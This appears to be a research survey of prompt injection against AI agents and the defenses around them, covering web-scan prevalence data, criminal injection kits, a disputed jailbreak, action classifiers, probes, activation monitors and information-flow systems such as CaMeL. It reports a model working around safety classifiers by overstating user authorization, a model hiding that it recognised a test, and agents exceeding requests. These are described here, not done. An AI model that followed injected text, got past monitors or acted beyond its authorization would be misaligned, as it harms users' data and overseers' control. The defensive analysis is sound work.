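| Group | Sample | Period | What it counted | Result |
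|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Archive snapshots of 2–3 billion pages each | November 2025 to February 2026 | Injections on web pages, sorted by purpose | Malicious ones up 32%; no totals |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus 3,346 results from two internet-scanning services | October 2025 for the archive | Injections confirmed by review | 15,387 on 11,722 pages |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data, size not given | Not given | Injections on web pages, sorted by intent | 12 cases described; shares but no total |
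| Check Point Research | Prompts it observed, number not given | March to May 2026 | Longer malicious texts in prompts | Up about fivefold, to nearly 1% of prompts |

Only Khodayari and colleagues give enough detail to calculate how common injections are. In the archive alone, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Agents may encounter injections at a different rate, because they don't read pages at random and an attacker can put text where they are likely to look. The search also relied on 3,963 known phrases, so it missed anything worded differently.

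Site operators had written 81% of these texts themselves, often to detect AI systems or keep them away from the content. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supply and the site publishes, such as job postings. Only 220 of the 12,075 were in comments and other contributions from visitors, which most resemble a malicious email in someone else's inbox.

In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such texts work on 13 models asked to summarize web pages. Smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because the structure made it clearer where the text belonged. Application developers can therefore reduce the risk by preserving the structure of the pages they pass to the model.

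In its April 2026 report, Google found much the same mixture of pranks, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to drive AI systems away. Few of the injections were meant to steal data, and those were crude. Google saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. The 32% increase it reported comes from repeated scans of the archive, but without totals it could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out email, most social media, and anything behind a login.

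Injections are hard to find because articles about them contain the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their initial matches. Google had Gemini sort its candidates and people check the results. Unit 42's article opens with a request that AI agents not follow its examples, which a simple search might well flag as an injection.

Unit 42 sees a more serious threat than Google does and writes that attackers are "actively" weaponizing the technique. The most common purpose it found, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% tried to destroy data, and 9.5% tried to get harmful content past an AI moderator. (Its chart shows 5.5% for the last group, but the other shares leave about 10%.) Individual pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal.

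The two companies disagree partly because Unit 42 rates severity by what a command is meant to do, so a hidden command to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Google found similar commands, judged them unlikely to succeed, and attributed most to people running experiments or pranks. Google's approach is more useful for estimating present danger. Unit 42's examples are better evidence of where attackers may be heading, especially a scam advertisement from December 2025 whose page contained 24 attempts to influence an AI ad reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad reviewer.

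Check Point's figure measures something different from the one page in 124,000, though it looks far more alarming. Check Point counted long malicious texts among the prompts it observed, and it infers that many came from outside content because attacks delivered that way tend to be longer. It doesn't give the number of prompts or define "longer", so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fivefold rise comes from real attackers, from customers testing their defenses, or from a change in who uses its products. Both Check Point and Google report an increase. The increase seems slow, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* likewise describes the web as slowly filling with traps for agents.

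### Criminals selling injection tools

In August 2026, news reports warned that criminals were building tools for prompt injection. The reports drew on Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July post about closed criminal forums. Sellers on those forums offered generators for malicious emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. This evidence belongs with the detected attempts, although the advertisements show preparation for attacks rather than attacks themselves.

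The calendar tool is the most worrying because some calendar programs add an invitation before the user accepts it, so an assistant that summarizes the day's meetings may read the attacker's text without the user doing anything. The PDF tool looks less impressive. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the hidden instruction in one sample, because of where the tool had put it.

Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and expects organizations to encounter them soon. It suggests, plausibly, that criminals have been slow to adopt them because deceiving people still works very well. In the November update to *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) still notes that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

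### Confirmed harm and missing counts

None of the four measurements identifies a user harmed by an injection. Proofpoint writes that the vast majority of reporting on the subject is based on research and speculation rather than observed exploitation. Check Point does report serious harm from attackers who direct agents themselves, including espionage campaigns linked to China and a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. Resistance to injection does not prevent this kind of misuse, because the attacker is the agent's own user.

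A lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's reply showed no sign of them, and a real thief also has reason to hide the attack. A victim may discover that private mail has leaked without learning that an assistant sent it. Companies also have little reason to publicize such cases.

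Failed attacks are just as hard to count. When an agent ignores a malicious email and writes a normal summary, usually nobody notices the attack. The web scans count texts aimed at agents, but not how many agents read or obeyed them. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a success rate in real use, because they know neither the number of successes nor the number of attempts.

Incident counts also don't show which models are easier to hijack. If ten incidents involved one developer's agent and two involved another's, the first might be easier to hijack, or it might have more users or more access to valuable data. Developers could use their own logs to publish how many injections their detectors flag per million tool results for each model. That would answer part of the question, but the count would leave out injections the detectors missed.

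### The dispute over Fable 5

The summer's most public argument was about jailbreaking. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to keep people from using it for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that someone got around the restriction within a week. Two separate claims circulated, and both should be classed as demonstrations.

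The first came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. Shortly after the launch, Pliny published screenshots of what appeared to be useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, a common weakness of language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

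The second claim had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 would identify software vulnerabilities if they presented the work as a routine repair. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. It adds that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected this defense. Tom's Hardware reports that he accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem and argued that a bypass for operating a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

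When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement did not mention. But Anthropic reported that all eight weaker models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

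Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Schneier's description is accurate in that Fable 5 did something its safeguards were supposed to block. Neither claim shows that anyone unlocked the dangerous abilities the safeguards mainly exist to contain. By June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. But most of the evidence on severity comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in resuming sales of its models.

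Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well it would block other techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

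## Classifiers and approval checks around the model

The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report screens users' requests. Other learned checks protect users from strangers. Claude's auto mode combines two of these, a probe that checks incoming tool results and an action classifier that checks outgoing tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps.

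Auto mode mainly replaces an older safeguard, asking the user before each risky action. People soon stop reading these requests, so asking may not be safer than using a classifier, even though users know best what they wanted.

### Why users approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that anyone is careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do say no to things they have read. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

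To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, though Willison points out that it would have let the other 11% through.

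The testers worked in a supplied environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the gap is so large that real developers could catch three times as many of the dangerous commands as these testers did and still miss more than half.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

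### The inbox under auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design for a coding agent, and the same steps apply to the inbox assistant. The assistant fetches the recent messages, and a probe scans them before they enter the model's context. If the stranger's message looks like an attempt to redirect the assistant, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. The probe doesn't remove the message, so the model still reads it and chooses what to do next.

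Suppose the model writes a call that forwards the private mail anyway. The call goes to the action classifier, another language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described). The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs; otherwise, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. The first stage keeps computation low, and the second allows many harmless actions that the first wrongly flagged.

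The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that the stranger's message can't influence the classifier directly, and the agent's own comments because a hijacked or overeager agent might argue that its action is safe. In the inbox case, the classifier is given a request for a summary followed by a call that sends private mail to an address the user never mentioned, and it should block that call whatever the stranger wrote.

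While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task and no attacker was involved, but an action classifier has to stop this behavior too.

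When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so the user will probably still get the summary. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier doesn't see the emails the assistant reads, so it can check where a message is being forwarded but not who asked for it. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the messages require, a colleague's request and a stranger's request can both lead to a forwarding call. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending secrets or code to outside destinations. A rule like that would block the stranger's request, and sometimes the colleague's as well.

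Subagents need separate treatment because they treat the main agent's instructions as coming from their user, so a task the real user never wanted would look authorized. The classifier checks each task before the main agent hands it over and reviews the subagent's actions when the results come back. If the subagent seems to have gone wrong, auto mode passes on its results with a warning instead of discarding them.

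### Results with and without the checks

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives results for the same models with and without these protections. The table shows results from the coding test with the newer version of Shade, for models that could think first. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Share remaining | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
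|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% | 38 | 36 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% | 40 | 39 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% | 36 | 35 |

Probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest rate for any model with probes on. They hardly changed the number of scenarios that Shade could break with 200 attempts. At a success rate of 18%, an attacker needs between five and six attempts on average. A probe is therefore a real obstacle to someone who can send only one email, but it does little to stop someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

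Anthropic doesn't report whether Shade's attacks were adapted to the probes. If they were adapted only to Claude models, Shade could probably do better against the probes with further adaptation, as Nasr and colleagues did against published detectors.

Probes did much less for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Shade's success rates against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with thinking did not change, though both were already below 0.2%. The rate against Fable 5 fell only from 2.50% to 1.93%. Probes did help Sonnet 5 without thinking, where the rate fell from 4.86% to 1.04%. Anthropic does not explain why probes generally helped less here, but injected text may be harder to detect in a screenshot than in a file.

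The browser test used auto mode, which runs both the probe and the action classifier. Without protection, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With auto mode, none succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also had no failures, and Fable 5 had one. The product, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, so the unprotected setup exists only for testing.

Zero is an impressive result, but it doesn't rule out some risk. Each scenario got ten attempts, which tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to treat the test as 110 trials than as 1,100. No failures in 110 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to almost 3%. The test also used attacks that nobody had adapted to auto mode.

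An outside test has a similar limitation, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several models in July. With permission checks off, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about how much such checks help. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review, a more restricted mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so about a third of the successful attacks remained. OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterward, so its current rate may be different.

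In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported bypassing auto mode on Opus 5 in most of a small number of runs. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the commissioned test did not include this attack.

### Whether the layers fail together

Two layers give the most protection when they fail independently. In that case,

*P*(both fail) = *P*(model fails) × *P*(check fails),

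so a model that falls for 20% of attacks behind a probe that misses 20% of them would leave 4%. If the attacks that fool the model also fool the probe, as many as 20% could get through.

Anthropic has good reason to expect the action classifier in auto mode to be somewhat independent of the agent. The classifier never sees the stranger's text, so wording that confuses the agent cannot confuse the classifier in the same way. Anthropic also acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent may get past the classifier too. This can happen if the resulting action looks like something the user wanted.

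The probe and the model are less separate, because both read the same text. The results for Sonnet 5 suggest that their failures may overlap. Almost every attempt worked against an unprotected Opus 5, so the 20% that remained with probes is a rough estimate of how often Shade's attacks get past the probe at all. If the layers were independent, probes should have reduced the rate against Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to about

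19.47% × 20% ≈ 3.9%.

The measured rate was 15.76%, four times as high. This may be because attacks that beat a resistant model also tend to pass the probe. The model and the probe may both catch crude attacks, such as a command that plainly doesn't belong in a file, but miss attacks that read like part of the task.

These ratios compare separate runs, though, and Anthropic has not published which attacks passed which layer. Shade may have written different attacks for different models, or the probe may work less well with Sonnet 5. The probe's warning also helps only if the model acts on it, and some models may do so less often than others. The gap is unlikely to come from one odd run, because Sonnet 5 without thinking shows the same pattern, with 93% of successful attempts remaining after probes were added. Against the older Shade, probes removed most of the attacks that worked on Sonnet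 5 with thinking, but only about two dozen had worked without probes.

Probes nearly erased the difference between two models. Without probes, attackers hijacked Opus 5 at almost five times the rate of Sonnet 5, but with probes the rates were 18.21% for Opus 5 and 15.76% for Sonnet 5. The figures without probes would therefore mislead anyone choosing between models for a product that uses them.

The study of 1,053 testers allows a more direct comparison, because both a person and auto mode judged each command. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5%). The commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot. Adding a human reviewer would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110. Six refusals is a small sample, but it gives little support to the idea that a tired human would catch much of what auto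 mode misses.

### When one safeguard weakens another

When a request triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier on Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, because Opus 4.8 is less capable at hacking. But the older model is also easier to hijack, so the switch leaves users more exposed to prompt injection.

Even the one browser attack that got past auto mode, against Fable 5, came through this handover.

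The browser results also indicate that the choice of fallback model matters more than the handover itself. Anthropic's biology classifier hands requests to Opus 5, a newer model. For Fable 5.1, this happened in about 5% of browser attempts, and one of those attacks succeeded, a rate of roughly 2%. When Opus 4.8 took over, the rate was about 17%. One success is too few for a precise comparison, but a fallback that resists injection well would probably remove most of the problem. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

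### False alarms

A check has to let harmless actions through as well as block dangerous ones, so both error rates matter. Anthropic measured both for each stage of the action classifier. The quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but the classifier then missed more of the dangerous actions.

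| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The inbox assistant has the same weakness, because the classifier may treat a vague request as permission for an injected action.

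If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, an agent that takes 500 of them will have two blocked on average. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually only has to try again. If each block ended the session, the agent could hardly do long tasks.

Developers can improve this balance over time. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones auto mode had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Apollo had kept back, where auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

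Anthropic's design post gives no false-alarm rate for the probe. Even a low rate could be a problem because attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one web page in 124,000. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless page in 1,000, an agent reading such pages would get about 124 false warnings for every real one. This may be why a warning is a better response than a block, although a model that keeps seeing false warnings might learn to discount them, as people do.

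The classifiers that trigger fallbacks can also make a model less useful for harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely between subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on ordinary graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions that Fable 5's safeguards stopped, and 55.56% when those questions counted as wrong, which means the safeguards stopped more than a third of the questions.

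Agents also lost some ability when tasks were diverted to Opus 4.8. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but more than for Opus 5. In September, it chose to give Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin temporarily while it worked on the false-alarm rate.

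### Monitors that read internal activity

Probes and action classifiers work from text, but some newer monitors inspect the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing that text. Such a monitor might detect that the agent has begun to treat the stranger's message as the user's request before it writes any tool call. The confusion that Ye and colleagues measured inside gpt-oss-20b makes this plausible.

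People can't read a model's activations directly. To translate them into words, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The rebuilding fails if the description leaves out too much, so training favors informative descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognized that it was being tested but had not said so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

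Monitors of this kind are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already bases monitors in its products on tools that translate models' internal activity, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

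## Limits on the agent's actions enforced by ordinary software

Probes, action classifiers and activation monitors can all make mistakes. Ordinary software can limit an agent with fixed rules instead. Attackers can't get past these rules just by rewording their attack, but they can still get past a rule that is badly written or leaves a way around it.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

The simplest limit is least privilege, such as leaving the sending tool out of an assistant that only summarizes mail. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this on AgentDojo in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Before the agent read any outside text, and so before an attacker could influence the choice, a model picked the tools that the user's request called for, and software removed the rest. Successful injections against an agent running on GPT-4o fell from 152 to 20.

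The attacks that still worked had to use tools the model had left in place. If the user wants the summary sent to a manager, the assistant keeps its sending tool, which can send anything to anyone.

Designers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that software seals off from the user's other files and accounts, so that a hijacked agent can damage only what is inside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a research agent that browses the web in a sandbox with none of the user's logged-in sessions. A malicious page that took full control of this agent still could not reach the user's bank account.

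A sandbox needs a restricted network connection too, because data can leave by many routes. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that even a tool that loads images or offers the user a link can carry stolen data to an attacker. Designers can therefore limit the agent to a list of approved addresses. Meta suggests a looser rule for a travel assistant that has to search the web. The assistant may visit addresses that a trusted source returned, but not addresses it composed itself, which could contain the user's data.

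Credentials also limit what an agent can do. An agent that uses the user's own login can do whatever the user can, whereas a separate key could allow it to read mail but not to send or delete it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorized. If a key permits sending, the agent can use it to send a summary the user requested or private mail an attacker requested.

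### Which combinations to avoid

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text the attacker can write, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. After researchers report an attack, vendors usually block the route the data took out. People who connect tools themselves don't get this protection, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely. The combination can be hard to notice because one tool may supply all three parts. For example, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

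Willison's rule is about data theft, so it doesn't cover a hijacked agent that deletes files or makes a payment. Meta's Rule of Two, based partly on the trifecta, is broader. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these powers in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. The table shows how Meta would apply the rule to an email assistant and what the user would give up in each case.

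| Power removed | Meta's design | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Processing untrusted input | Process mail only from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's mail |
| Reaching private data or sensitive systems | Run without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | Any use on a real inbox |
| Changing things or communicating outside | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Unattended replies to new people |

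An agent can also move from one design to another during a session. It might search the web first and then lose its outside connection before it accesses internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the agent may already have read an injection.

Human supervision is the weak part of the rule. Meta itself mentions users who confirm warnings blindly, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

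Both rules also treat each power as something an agent either has or lacks. But an assistant that reads the whole inbox and sends the manager a summary needs all three powers. Information-flow control is more fine-grained. It labels data by origin or secrecy and uses rules to restrict where the data may go and what it may influence. The agent can keep its powers while software blocks only particular uses of them.

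### CaMeL, from request to tool call

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on an idea of Willison's from 2023, which is to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fixes the tools to call, their order, and which result goes where.
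2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a tool returns the emails, the interpreter stores them in a variable, and the privileged model never sees them.
3. If the program needs something from the text, such as a summary or an address, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. An injection may fool this model, but the model can only return a wrong value.
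4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The labels follow the value into anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels. The policy allows the call or denies it.

In the inbox example, the user asks for a summary, so the program fetches the recent messages, has the quarantined model summarize them, and shows the result. The quarantined model reads the stranger's instruction to forward private mail, but it cannot send anything. The program has no sending step either, so there is no forwarding call for the policy to check.

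The policy matters when the user's own request involves sending something. Suppose the user wants the summary sent to Bob, whose address is somewhere in the mail. The program then includes a sending step that takes the recipient from the quarantined model. The stranger can't add a step, but might get that model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. The policy then blocks the sending call because the recipient is labeled as coming from an untrusted email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through such a case in a formal model of CaMeL and confirms that a recipient taken from an email stays untrusted. Policies can also protect confidential information. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a rule that stops confidential documents from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

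This policy would block the message even if the quarantined model had found Bob's real address, because the label records only where the address came from. The user therefore has to confirm that the address is correct.

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a branch to the program, though it can influence which branch runs. If the user asks for a text message whenever an urgent email arrives, a stranger can trigger the text message by writing an email that seems urgent, but can't make the agent do anything else.

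### How FIDES and Progent differ

CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything, whereas FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

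FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables. The model may open a variable, but whatever it decides afterward counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, software can check two rules:

- A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data may run only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is everyone who would receive the data and *S* is everyone who may read it.

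In the inbox example, an agent that has opened the stranger's message can no longer send mail to an outside address, whether or not the message fooled it.

FIDES lets the agent use untrusted text without losing all of these powers. The agent can ask a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries too little information to contain an injected instruction, so the policy may let the agent act on it.

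*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses rules about tool names and arguments rather than labels on data. It blocks any tool call that no rule allows. (This is a different Shi from the one who led Google's Gemini study.) A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Progent's example is close to the inbox case. A user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's to-do email, which are to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The first list allows only a search for Alice's email. After reading that email, the policy model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

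The injection might also persuade the policy model to propose a rule for sending email. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the lists. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that list *P* allows, a new list *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any list that would allow even one new call needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes did.

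| System | What it labels | What it checks before a tool call | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Each value's source and permitted readers | The call's arguments and their labels; the program already fixes the possible calls | People, for each set of tools |
| FIDES | Trust and permitted readers of all data | Whether the call is trusted and whether its recipients may read the data | People, who also decide how to label each data source |
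| Progent | Nothing | The tool's name and arguments | A language model, for each request; people can add fixed rules |

### Results against fixed attacks

All three systems did well on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The table gives the published results with and without each system. These results can't be used to rank the systems because the tests used different models and methods.

| System | Model | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
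|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | | none of the kinds it covers | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | | about the same as without |

The FIDES completion rates were measured without attacks and averaged over AgentDojo's four environments. Two choices helped Costa and colleagues reach zero successful attacks. They labeled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company that deploys such a system has no list of the fields attackers will use. They also discounted three successes that AgentDojo had recorded, because they judged that no real hijacking had occurred.

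Most of the drop from 84% to 50% happened because GPT-4o often made mistakes when it had to work with variables instead of text. Even with the policy checks switched off, FIDES completed only 61% of the tasks. The checks lowered this by about 11 points more. Better models should reduce the loss from mistakes with variables. In the travel environment, for example, FIDES completed 68% of the tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

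Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every proposed change, so the solver's comparison never blocked anything. The result therefore mostly measures how rarely the policy model fell for these attacks, not how well a fixed rule stopped them. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Even without later changes, the first list of rules reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%.

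### Adaptive tests

Near-zero success rates for fixed attacks had already misled developers about filters and prompting defenses. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned that the same could happen with software-enforced limits. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents. They reviewed CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and four similar systems and concluded that developers had validated all seven only on fixed attacks.

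That is a little too strong, as the review later acknowledges. Progent's developers had attacked their own policy model with adaptive injections and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. But nobody had put these systems through a common, independent test against attackers who knew the defense, like the one Nasr and colleagues ran on the 12 defenses they broke.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own small test of Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model, as both the agent and the policy model. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorized, to try to get the policy model to add a rule allowing it.

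| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. The test covered only eight user tasks in each of three environments, and in one environment no attack worked even without a defense. The result is therefore weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker.

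In a broader test, Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo, the automated attacker that learns only whether each attempt succeeded, against CaMeL and Progent with five models. They did not test FIDES.

| Model | Hijacked, no defense | Hijacked, Progent | Hijacked, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
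| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
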